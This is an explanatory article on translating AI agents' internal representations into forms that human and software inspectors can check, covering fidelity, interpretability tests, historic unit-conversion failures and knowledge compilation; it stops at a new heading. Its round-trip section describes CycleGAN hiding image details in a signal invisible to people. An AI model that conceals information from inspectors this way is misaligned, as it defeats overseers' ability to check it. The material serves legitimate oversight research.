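# Translating an AI agent's internal representations for human and software inspectors

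## What is translated, for whom, and how information is lost

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. The form in which it stores and uses information is its *native representation*. Engineers choose this form, or a training process arrives at it, because it suits the agent's computation. People who want to know what the agent is about to do usually cannot read it, so they need a *translator*, which is a procedure or model that converts the native representation into a *target format*. The person or program that reads the result is the *inspector*. The *overseer*, who is often the same person, uses the inspector's report to make decisions about the agent, such as whether to let it run or switch it off.

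An agent's native representations vary in how closely they resemble what a person would write down. A *state estimate* is the agent's record of the current state of its world. A *plan* is a sequence of actions from a given starting state to a goal. *Reactive rules*, which machine learning researchers call a *policy*, map the current situation to the next action, with no stored sequence. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one position in its input. Activations are the hardest of these to read because nobody assigned the numbers a meaning.

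Agents built on large language models mix several such forms. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026; preprint with a publication date of November 2027) divides such an agent into its model, its reusable artifacts (memories, instructions, skill descriptions) and its harness, the surrounding software that assembles the model's context, calls tools and handles retries. The agent's policy depends on all three, so even a flawless translation of the model's weights can miss a rule in the harness. A log of the agent's actions does not fill this gap, because it records what happened in one episode but not what the agent would have done in another.

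### A warehouse robot and its two inspectors

For example, a warehouse robot might have to fetch a parcel from behind a door. Twenty yes/no features describe its world, such as whether the door is open, whether the robot is next to it, whether the gripper holds anything, and whether the battery is more than a quarter full. These features allow $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ situations. Eight storage bays lie behind the door, numbered 1 to 4 on the left and 5 to 8 on the right, and the robot separately stores the number of the bay that holds the parcel. An inspector might ask to see the robot's destination, its plan, or its learned controller, a neural network that takes in the features and the bay number and outputs the next action.

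| Item | How the robot stores it | What a person can use | What a model checker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Three binary digits | "Bay 5" | A variable with eight permitted values |
| Plan | A list of action codes | "Open the door, drive to bay 5, take the parcel, come back" | Every action with its exact preconditions and its effects on the 20 features |
| Learned controller | Network weights, plus new activations at each step | A few rules, such as "if the door is shut, open it first" | The next action in every situation, as a table or an equivalent formula |

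A model checker is a program that tests whether a property, such as "the robot never drives into a closed door", holds in every situation a formal description allows. It needs a complete description. If the description leaves out what happens when the battery runs flat, the checker can prove the property only for a robot whose battery never runs flat. A person would fill in the missing detail from experience, without noticing and sometimes wrongly.

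By contrast, a complete translation can be too long for a person to read. Reading the controller's full table for a single destination, at one row per second without sleep, would take about twelve days. Even a short plan can grow enormously when someone rewrites it as rules for every situation. So a translation that is good for the checker may be worthless to a person, even if it is perfectly accurate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point in a remark about circuits, the parts of a neural network that carry out some task. The paper counts a simpler causal model as a faithful interpretation of a circuit if their outputs differ by less than a chosen margin. By that standard, any circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

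### Fidelity, omission, fabrication and cost

Nobody can grade a translation without knowing which questions it has to answer. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, build this into their definition. They take a record $D$, a description $T(D)$ and a family of questions. The description preserves fidelity for that family if the answer to each question $q$ is a function of the description alone, which in terms of probability means

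$$H(q(D) \mid T(D)) = 0.$$

Here $H(A \mid B)$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $A$ that remains for someone who knows $B$. Their example comes from insurance: the summary "loss development was adverse" settles whether the development was adverse and settles nothing about the figures. (This is a position paper by authors affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and it promotes an alternative to language models. The definition stands without the promotion.)

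The definition is slightly too permissive for an overseer. If a faulty translator reports every bay as the next one up, with bay 5 as "bay 6" and bay 8 as "bay 1", the true bay is still a function of the report. The translation therefore passes under the definition, even though anyone who reads the report in the ordinary way will be wrong about the bay. A stricter notion, *fidelity*, takes the reader into account. It is how far the answers that an inspector reads from the translation agree with answers computed from the native representation, for a stated set of questions. Fidelity is a matter of degree and depends on the questions chosen.

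A translation can fall short in two ways. It can leave out something that the native representation contains (*omission*), or state something that the native representation does not contain (*fabrication*). In papers on language models, fabrication is usually called confabulation or hallucination. If the robot's report reads "bay 5, because the battery is low" but the battery level did not affect the choice of bay, the stated reason is a fabrication, even if it sounds sensible.

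*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) measured fabrication and omission in GPT-4's short descriptions of what single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, respond to. The paper treated each description as a prediction about which pieces of text would activate the neuron. Its figures cover only the top 0.6% of neurons, those that GPT-4's own scoring rated as well explained. Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the activations that the descriptions predicted did not occur, which is roughly the rate of fabrication. Recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the activations that did occur, which is roughly the rate of omission.

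The errors also differ in how easily an overseer can catch them. An inspector who asks about something the translation omits will notice the gap, but a fabrication would give them a wrong answer. An inspector who doesn't think to ask can easily mistake an omission for a sign that there was nothing to report. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, worry about a regulator who has heard that a tool reveals a model's "true thoughts" and then takes the absence of an incriminating explanation as exoneration.

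*Translation cost* covers the work of building and running the translator, the size of its output, and the inspector's time. Some of these can be small while others are large. Printing the robot's destination requires very little of any of them. Printing the controller's full table for a single destination takes a few lines of code and almost no computing, but reading it takes twelve days. With large neural networks, the work often falls on the people who run the translation. Šekrst and Geld describe a method for tracing how a language model reached one answer. It required a great deal of human effort for each prompt, on top of the computing needed to train a readable stand-in for the model, so an overseer might be able to use it on ten prompts but not on ten million.

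### What a translation cannot add

Information theory sets a ceiling on all of this. Write $N$ for the native representation, $T$ for the translation and $A$ for whatever the inspector concludes. If the translator works only from $N$, and the inspector only from $T$, the three form a chain $N \to T \to A$ in which each link depends only on the one before it. The *data-processing inequality* then holds:

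$$I(N;A) \le I(N;T).$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. No amount of processing after the translation can recover information that the translation dropped. Likewise, the translation $T$ contains no more information than $N$ about any particular fact $Q$, so $I(Q;T) \le I(Q;N)$.

The robot's destination is one of eight equally likely bays, so it carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the translator reports only "left" or "right", four equally likely bays remain. That leaves $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty, so the report has kept $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. For an inspector who needs to know the exact bay, the report loses two thirds of the information, and the inspector's best guess is right one time in four. If the overseer only needs to know which aisle to clear of people, the report loses nothing, because the answer is a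 single bit and the report includes it.

Wang and Dai (2026) generalize this in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, a paper on communication between machines. They treat two messages as equivalent if both lead to the same forecast of whatever the receiver wants to predict. They prove that this forecast, a full probability distribution over outcomes, is sufficient for the receiver and also minimal, meaning that any representation that serves the receiver perfectly must contain enough information to reconstruct it. For the aisle question, bays 1 to 4 are equivalent, and a translator has to preserve only "left". This is hard to apply in oversight because the minimum depends on the question, and overseers often think of the important question after someone has discarded the rest of the information.

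How badly does an inspector fare on a question that the translation does not settle? Vandeventer and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from a standard result, Fano's inequality. If the question has $m$ possible answers and $\eta$ bits of uncertainty remain after reading the description, then

$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac{\eta - 1}{\log_2(m-1)}.$$

They state the bound for $m \ge 2$, but it needs $m > 2$, since with two answers the denominator is zero. For the robot, $\eta = 2$ and $m = 8$, which gives an error rate of at least $1/\log_2 7 \approx 0.36$. The true error rate is 0.75, so the bound is loose here. It is still interesting because it does not depend on the reader's intelligence, and a brilliant inspector given the report "left" does no better than a dull one.

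The inequality also reveals false precision. Suppose a translator can extract only the side of the building but must fill in a form that requires a bay number, so it picks one of the four bays on the correct side at random. Its reports, such as "bay 3" or "bay 7", appear to carry 3 bits but carry only 1. Three in four name the wrong bay, and a reader can't tell from the wording which information came from the robot and which the translator made up.

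In practice, the translator often sees more than the native representation, contrary to the assumption above. A *verbalizer*, a language model trained to produce text about an activation it is given, may also have access to the text that the inspected model was reading. It could then say true and relevant things without using the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) asks whether verbalizers need the activations to do well in existing evaluations. If a verbalizer can score well from that text alone, the evaluation is measuring something other than translation. The obvious control is to repeat the test without the activations and credit the translator only with the difference in score.

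### What a translation can unlock

If translation can only lose information, it may seem odd that anyone should pay for it. The reason is that mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They describe a reader by a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. The uncertainty that such a reader has about a fact $Q$, given some data $X$, is the average penalty under the best rule available to it:

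$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Q \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Q)\right],$$

where $f[X](Q)$ is the probability that rule $f$, having seen $X$, gave to what turned out to be the truth. *Usable information* is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader gets to see $X$ instead of nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Q) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Q \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Q \mid X).$$

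If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with whatever a reader wants to predict, because a reader with unlimited computing power could compute either from the other. But a human reader can get almost no usable information from the encrypted message and may get a lot from the plain text.

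Suppose the robot's network stores the parcel's side as two independent binary digits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, where equal digits mean left and unequal digits mean right. Together the digits determine the side, so they hold 1 bit of information about it. An inspector who can read only one digit, whichever it is, still has even odds of guessing the side, so the information usable to that inspector is 0 bits. A translator that compares the digits and prints "left" or "right" raises the usable information to 1 bit without adding anything to what the robot stored. Neural networks also encode facts in ways like this, on a larger scale. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a fact in a highly nonlinear way can hold a lot of information about it but very little that a given reader can use.

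*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further and separates the structure that a bounded observer can learn from the part that looks random to that observer. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would simulate the grid, but a limited observer does better to learn which types of object emerge in it and how they move and interact, although none of these objects appears in the rules. Good translations for people often describe emergent patterns like these. For example, "the robot goes round obstacles on the left" is not written anywhere in the controller's weights, but it may be the most useful thing to report about them.

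An inspector can make the same mistake for different reasons. Wang and Dai split a receiver's total error into value lost in communication, value that arrived but that no predictor of the receiver's type could extract, and value that such a predictor could have extracted but the deployed one did not. For example, an inspector may not learn of the closed door because the report omitted it, because the report used a notation the inspector cannot read, or because the inspector overlooked a readable mention of it. The first problem calls for a fuller report, the second for a different target format, and the third for a better inspector.

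### Round trips

The general check on a translator that takes the least work is the *round trip*, which translates the native representation out, translates the result back, and compares it with the original. For the robot's destination, the digits for 5 become "bay 5" and then the digits for 5 again. The check needs no human labels or agreed true description, which makes it attractive for activations, since nobody has such a description of them.

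A successful round trip shows that the translation holds enough information for the particular back-translator in use to rebuild the original, but not that the translation means what it appears to mean. The faulty translator that reports every bay as the next one up passes perfectly if the back-translator subtracts one. Šekrst and Geld make this objection to natural language autoencoders, which put activations into English and score the English by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. They argue that the score tests whether a sentence identifies the activation, which a sentence can do while describing it wrongly.

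An earlier example comes from image translation. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a system trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps to turn photographs into maps and back again, with a penalty whenever the returned photograph differed from the original. The returned photographs were almost perfect, even including a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. The network had hidden the dots in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal that people cannot see. Adding noise of about 1% of the brightness range to the map changed the reconstruction drastically, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

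Evaluators can test for that fragility by altering the translation in ways that make no difference to its intended reader, such as compressing the map or paraphrasing the sentence, and then reconstructing the original representation from the altered version. If the reconstruction fails, the information was carried by details that the reader cannot use.

A failed round trip needs careful interpretation too, because the translation may still serve its purpose. "Left" cannot be turned back into "bay 3", but it correctly answers the aisle question. The failure may also come from a poor back-translator.

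### Interventions

A stricter check is the *intervention test*, in which an inspector edits the translation, writes the edit back into the native representation, lets the agent run, and sees whether its behaviour changes as the edited translation predicts. If the inspector changes "bay 5" to "bay 3" and writes that back, the robot should drive to bay 3. The faulty translator fails this test because its partner turns "bay 3" into the digits for 2, so the robot drives to bay 2.

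Šekrst and Geld take their benchmark from an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". One weakness is that the features belonged to a readable stand-in for the model, but the answer came from the model itself. If the account of the intermediate step had been wrong, the predicted effect would probably not have appeared.

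Unlike observation, the test can distinguish information that a network *uses* from information that it only *encodes*. In the 2023 neuron study, the observational results were mediocre, as described above, and the interventions produced no evidence that the neurons had any causal role in handling the concepts named in their descriptions.

Even with an intervention, several descriptions may predict the same effect. If writing a 3 into the robot's memory sends it to bay 3, the number could mean "the parcel is in bay 3" or "wait at bay 3 for instructions", and telling these apart takes a different experiment, such as moving the parcel. Edits can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself. A record in which the gripper both holds the parcel and is empty will produce some behaviour, but that behaviour is weak evidence of how the robot normally operates. For these reasons,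 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The explanation must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered.

A translator that is too powerful can appear to find an algorithm in a network that doesn't carry it out. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm. Researchers learn a reversible map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap in the value that a variable takes on a different input, map back, and count how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most published work allows only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that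 without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. On a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something, their maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

In such a case, the map performs the computation, not the network. Restricting translators to linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They also found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, so the simplicity of a successful translator may provide some evidence that the score alone does not.

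## Exact conversions of units, numbers and logical formulas

Some translations should lose no information. A robot may store distances in millimetres when its inspector wants metres, or positions relative to its own body when the inspector has a floor plan. It may also have a variable called "v17" that the inspector would rather see as "door open". Each of these conversions preserves all the information because it is an *invertible map*, a rule $f$ with a partner $g$ that recovers the original from every converted value, so that $g(f(x)) = x$.

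These conversions also take little computation. Changing a unit takes one multiplication. Converting a point's coordinates from the robot's frame of reference to the building's takes a rotation and a shift, $p' = Rp + t$, or nine multiplications and nine additions in three dimensions. Renaming a variable takes one table lookup, provided the table gives every variable its own name. The work per item is constant, so converting a million log entries takes a million times as much work as converting one, however complicated the agent is.

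In practice, the guarantee holds only if the reader has the right label for each number and the target format has enough range to hold every value that occurs and enough precision to keep the differences that matter. Failing to meet each of these three conditions has led to a well-documented accident. In all three accidents, the reader was another program, which lacked the common sense to catch the error.

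### A wrong label on Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on arrival at Mars in September 1999. On the way, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove momentum built up in its flywheels. After each firing, a program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to estimate the spacecraft's path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the program wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds, although the file's specification required newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the program recorded an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second.

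Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected because sunlight pressing on the spacecraft's asymmetrical solar array kept adding momentum. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars at the first closest approach. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km during the final week, and to as little as 110 km about an hour before arrival. The spacecraft could survive at 80 km, but when the navigators later repeated the calculation with the correct units, they got 57 km.

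A round trip would not have caught this mistake, because the program that wrote the file would have read its own pounds back as pounds. A wrong label shows up only when someone compares the translation with an independent source. The board found two missed opportunities to do so. First, apparently nobody ran an end-to-end test of the ground software against the file's specification. Second, the spacecraft's own computer made the same calculation in the correct units and sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators did not know about those data until long after launch. The board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have revealed the problem.

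The navigators noticed in April 1999, within about a week of first using the files, that something was wrong. But they relied mainly on the Doppler shift of the radio signal, which measures only motion along the line of sight, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to it. They also pursued the discrepancy by e-mail instead of through the project's formal system for reporting anomalies.

### Too little range on Ariane 501

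The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the conversion of a single number. The rocket's guidance unit stored a quantity related to horizontal velocity as a 64-bit floating-point number. The software converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

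A second mistranslation then destroyed the rocket. After the overflow, the failed unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that those values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. That was true of Ariane 4, which used practically the same software, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation also served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff.

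Comparing the permitted range of each variable with the planned trajectory would have caught the error. The board found no evidence that anyone had done this for the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. The board also described a ground test that would have exposed the failure by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. A conversion that is exact in one setting can overflow in another, so engineers need to repeat the range check whenever an agent moves to a new setting.

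### Too little precision in the Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) investigated the failure for Congress and found a rounding error. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the system's clock kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that number into seconds using registers only 24 bits long.

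One tenth has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal:

$$0.1 = 0.000110011001100\ldots_2$$

The computer had to cut this off somewhere. GAO did not publish the binary arithmetic, but its figures match a cut after 23 binary places, which makes each tenth of a second too short by about $9.54 \times 10^{-8}$ seconds. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths, so the error was $3{,}600{,}000 \times 9.54 \times 10^{-8} \approx 0.343$ seconds. A fast missile travels far enough in that time that the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

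| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the area searched (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system would lose its target after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The converted time was never wrong by more than about one part in a million, so a test that allowed a small percentage error would have passed. A round-trip test that converted the seconds back to tenths and rounded to the nearest whole number would also have passed for about the first fourteen hours. Catching the error required either a test at least as long as the longest real run or a simple calculation that multiplied the error per tick by the number of ticks and compared the result with the error the radar could tolerate.

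The Army had the data to do this. On 11 February it received Israeli recordings in which the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. By straight-line extrapolation, that happens after 20 hours, but nobody worked this out at the time because officials assumed that no one ran the system for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

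### Exact translations that are too long

A correct conversion in any of these three cases would have taken almost no computation, but translating a logical formula exactly can take more than is feasible, even if nobody makes a mistake.

Suppose a robot must pass through 20 doors, and at each one it needs either an access code or a guard's permission. Write $x_i$ for "the robot has the code for door $i$" and $y_i$ for "a guard has given permission at door $i$". The whole rule is short:

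$$(x_1 \lor y_1) \land (x_2 \lor y_2) \land \cdots \land (x_{20} \lor y_{20}),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". An inspector might instead want a list of alternatives, each of which is a complete way of complying. With two doors there are four: both codes, the first code and the second permission, the first permission and the second code, or both permissions. Each further door doubles the list, so $n$ doors give $2^n$ alternatives. The rule for 20 doors has 40 symbols. The list has 1,048,576 entries of 20 symbols each.

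Any correct list needs at least $2^n$ entries. There are $2^n$ situations in which the robot has exactly one of the two authorisations, the code or the permission, at every door. Any two of these situations differ at some door, where the robot has only the code in one and only the permission in the other. An entry that covered both situations could not require either authorisation at that door, so it would wrongly let the robot through with neither. Each situation therefore needs its own entry.

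The two versions are logically equivalent, so the difference in length comes entirely from the choice of target format.

### The knowledge compilation map

Computer scientists study this choice as *knowledge compilation*, which means translating a formula once into a form that lets a program answer many later questions quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) compares more than a dozen formats in three respects: how compactly each can express formulas, which questions a program can answer quickly from formulas in that format, and which operations it can perform on them quickly. "Quickly" means in time polynomial in the size of the compiled formula. One format is at least as *succinct* as another if it can express everything the other can with at most a polynomial increase in size.

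All the formats are networks of "and" and "or" nodes with simple statements, or their negations, at the ends, but they impose different restrictions. In *decomposable negation normal form* (DNNF), the parts that an "and" joins must not share variables. The rule about the doors already satisfies this condition, and its network has only 60 links. A program can check each door separately because a choice at one door cannot conflict with a choice at another.

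*Deterministic* DNNF (d-DNNF) also requires the alternatives under an "or" to be mutually exclusive. Rewriting "code or permission" as "code, or no code but permission" meets this condition and raises the total to 100 links. A program can then count the permitted situations without listing them. Three of the four combinations of code and permission are acceptable at each door, so there are $3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$ permitted situations.

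An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD) is an even more restrictive form, a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, always in the same order. If it deals with one door after another, the rule needs 40 tests. If it tests all the codes before the permissions, it needs a separate branch for each possible set of doors that still need permission. There are $2^{20}$ such sets, so the chart grows to about two million tests.

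The least compact format in the comparison is a plain list of every permitted situation, which for this rule would have almost 3.5 billion entries. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, the four formats, from most to least succinct, are DNNF, d-DNNF, OBDD and the list. The more restrictive formats take more space but usually support more questions.

| Inspector's question | Operation | DNNF | d-DNNF | OBDD, fixed order | List |
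|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any situation permitted at all? | Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does "the door is open or the robot is not driving" always hold? | Clausal entailment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many situations are permitted? | Model counting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do two rule sets permit the same situations? | Equivalence | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| What do the rules imply if the door is shut? | Conditioning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
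| What remains without the robot's internal bookkeeping variables? | Forgetting | Yes | No | No | Yes |

"No" means that no fast general method exists. In most cases this assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their solutions are easy to check. For d-DNNF, there is a fast randomised equivalence test, but Darwiche and Marquis knew of no fast test that is always right.

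They also distinguish formats that people can read and write fairly easily from formats meant only for computation. The most powerful formats for computation are unsuitable for people. A human inspector would therefore read answers to questions, not the compiled formula, and would have to trust both the compiler and the program that answers the questions.

### Choosing a format from the inspector's questions

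Darwiche and Marquis advise people to list the questions and operations that an application needs and then take the most succinct format that supports all of them. For an inspector, this gives a procedure:

1. Write down the overseer's questions before choosing a format.
2. Match each question to an operation. "Suppose the battery is flat" is conditioning, and "ignore the internal timers" is forgetting.
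3. Eliminate every format that cannot perform all of these operations quickly.
4. Compile into the most succinct format that remains, and check how large the result is.
5. If it is too large, drop a question, divide the work between two formats, or settle for an approximation.

Suppose the overseer wants to know how many situations the rules permit, counting only the variables that people can observe. This requires forgetting the internal variables and then counting. Of the formats compared, only the full list supports both operations quickly, and the list may be far too long. A translator could instead forget the internal variables in DNNF, compile the result into d-DNNF, and count there. The second compilation may still be slow, because the intermediate formula may not have a small deterministic version.

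Choosing a target format only by the questions it answers quickly, without considering the operations it supports, can easily lead to a bad choice. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) evaluates a format that stores example situations labelled true or false and gives every new situation the label of its nearest example. The format supports fast tests of consistency and clausal entailment, among others, but the paper describes it as a poor target because it doesn't support fast conditioning. An inspector could check whether a rule always holds, but could not quickly fix "the door is shut" as true and work with a description of the remaining possibilities.

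The fourth step includes a check on size because the map compares worst cases, and the size of a particular formula can be very different. Barrett (2004), in *From Hybrid Systems to Universal Plans via Domain Compilation*, compiled small planning problems into DNNF so that a robot could find its next action in one pass through the network. For a world of three blocks and 18 possible actions, the network had 478 nodes for one-step plans and 3,976 for four-step plans. A list of all four-action sequences would have had $18^4 = 104{,}976$ entries. Adding rules about which actions exclude each other reduced the 3,976 nodes to 2,800, but in a problem about refuelling aircraft the same change increased the network from 275 nodes to 289. The compiler also made some random choices, and its output for the same problem sometimes varied in size by a factor of two.

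Unless another widely believed conjecture is false, no format can represent every formula compactly and also allow fast tests of clausal entailment. For some rule sets, the inspector therefore has to accept a huge translation, slow answers, or an inexact translation.

### Approximations with a known direction of error

If an inspector has to accept errors, it helps to know which kind to expect. *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) replaces a difficult formula with two easier ones. The *upper bound* is a weaker statement that permits every situation the original permits, and perhaps some others. Everything that follows from it also follows from the original, so using it can cause omissions but not fabrications. The *lower bound* is a stronger statement that permits only situations the original permits, and perhaps not all of them. Everything that follows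 from the original also follows from it, so using it can cause fabrications but not omissions.

To find out whether a claim follows from the original, a program tests it against both:

- If the claim follows from the upper bound, the answer is yes.
- If the claim does not follow from the lower bound, the answer is no.
- Otherwise the answer is "don't know", and the program can either stop there or do the slow calculation on the original.

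Kautz and Selman build their bounds from *Horn clauses*, which are statements with at most one unnegated part, such as "if the door is shut and the battery is low, the robot waits". A program can test a claim against a set of Horn clauses in time proportional to their combined length. However, some statements, such as "the left sensor or the right sensor is blocked", are not equivalent to any set of Horn clauses.

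This example adapts one of theirs to a robot. Let $a$ mean that the left sensor is blocked, $b$ that the right sensor is blocked, and $c$ that the robot stops. The rules are "if $a$ then $c$", "if $b$ then $c$", and "$a$ or $b$". The tightest Horn upper bound is $c$. The two best lower bounds are "$a$ and $c$" and "$b$ and $c$", and a program might use the first.

| Does this follow from the rules? | From the upper bound | From the lower bound | Program's answer | True answer |
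|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The right sensor is blocked | No | No | No | No |
| The left sensor is blocked | No | Yes | Don't know | No |
| At least one sensor is blocked | No | Yes | Don't know | Yes |

The program never gives a wrong answer, but a "no" means that the claim does not follow from the rules, not that it is false. The right sensor might well be blocked. A "no" is still useful to an overseer who asked for a guarantee. The lower bound then permits a situation in which the claim fails, and the original rules permit it too, so the overseer has a real counterexample to investigate.

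### What the bounds cost and how much they leave out

A lower bound never has to be longer than the original. The program takes each statement that isn't a Horn clause, deletes all but one of its unnegated parts, and searches for the combination of deletions that gives the weakest result. An upper bound can be exponentially longer. In one of Kautz and Selman's examples, four rules about who counts as a cognitive scientist require an upper bound of eight Horn clauses. With 20 conditions instead of three, the example has 21 rules and requires more than a million Horn clauses.

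A few new terms can sometimes prevent this. Kautz and Selman define a "computer science buff" as someone who is a computer scientist or reads the computer scientist John McCarthy, and add similar terms for philosophy and psychology. The upper bound then needs only seven clauses, or 41 in the version with 20 conditions, but the inspector has to learn the new terms. Kautz and Selman also proved that, under a standard assumption, some formulas have no compact upper bound even with new terms.

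To measure the benefit, Kautz and Selman generated 40 random formulas of a kind known to be difficult, with between 75 and 200 variables. Their bounds were especially crude, consisting only of single facts, but still answered between 66% and 88% of random questions about statements with two or three parts. For formulas with 200 variables, 1,000 two-part questions took 12,962 seconds without the bounds and 55 seconds with them, including the slow calculation whenever the bounds failed. Computing the bounds took about an hour and five minutes, which was less than the time they saved over those 1,000 questions. For formulas with 75 variables, the bounds took about six minutes to compute and saved only 207 seconds per 1,000 questions, so an inspector would need to ask about 1,700 questions to make up the time spent computing them.

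These results probably make the method look better than it is. Schachte, Søndergaard and colleagues (2010), in *Information loss in knowledge compilation*, point out that nearly half of such random formulas permit no situation at all and that the others usually permit few. The method can do much worse on other formulas. An example is the rule "at most one of the robot's 20 safety sensors is off", written with one variable per sensor that is true when the sensor is on. It permits 21 situations, one with every sensor on and 20 with a single sensor off. Its tightest Horn upper bound permits all 1,048,576 combinations, so it rules nothing out. The bound is still correct, so a program that used it would never give a wrong "yes", but none of its "yes" answers would be informative.

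Lower bounds have a different weakness. A formula can have many lower bounds that cannot be improved, and they can differ greatly in what they permit. Schachte and colleagues cite a formula with 20 variables where one such bound permits a single situation and another permits 131,072. A translator that chooses the first bound will answer "don't know" far more often than necessary.

They also found a partial remedy, which is to use the Horn upper bound together with its mirror image, in which each statement has at most one negated part. Any statement with three parts has either at most one negated part or at most one unnegated part, so one of the two bounds always gives an exact answer about it, without a lower bound. For example, the sensor rule "sensor 1 or sensor 2 is on" has no negated parts, so the mirror-image bound can represent it exactly.

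Bounds also go out of date when the original formula changes. *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* notes that Kautz and Selman's method does not handle such changes, and that even a small upper bound may take exponential time to compute. An overseer whose agent keeps learning would have to recompute the bounds repeatedly or rely on bounds that no longer enclose the agent's current rules, and so lose the guarantee about the direction of error.

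Another approach limits the number of errors instead of their direction. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (2020) studies how large a translation must be, in formats that can express any formula, if it may be wrong in only a limited number of situations. Such a translation suits an inspector who wants to estimate how often something happens, but it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Even if it is wrong in just one of the robot's 1,048,576 situations, that may be the one where the robot drives into a closed door. With an upper bound, if the translation rules out driving into a closed door, the robot's rules do too, even though the translation might permit thousands of situations that the rules forbid.

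## Turning a plan into reactive rules

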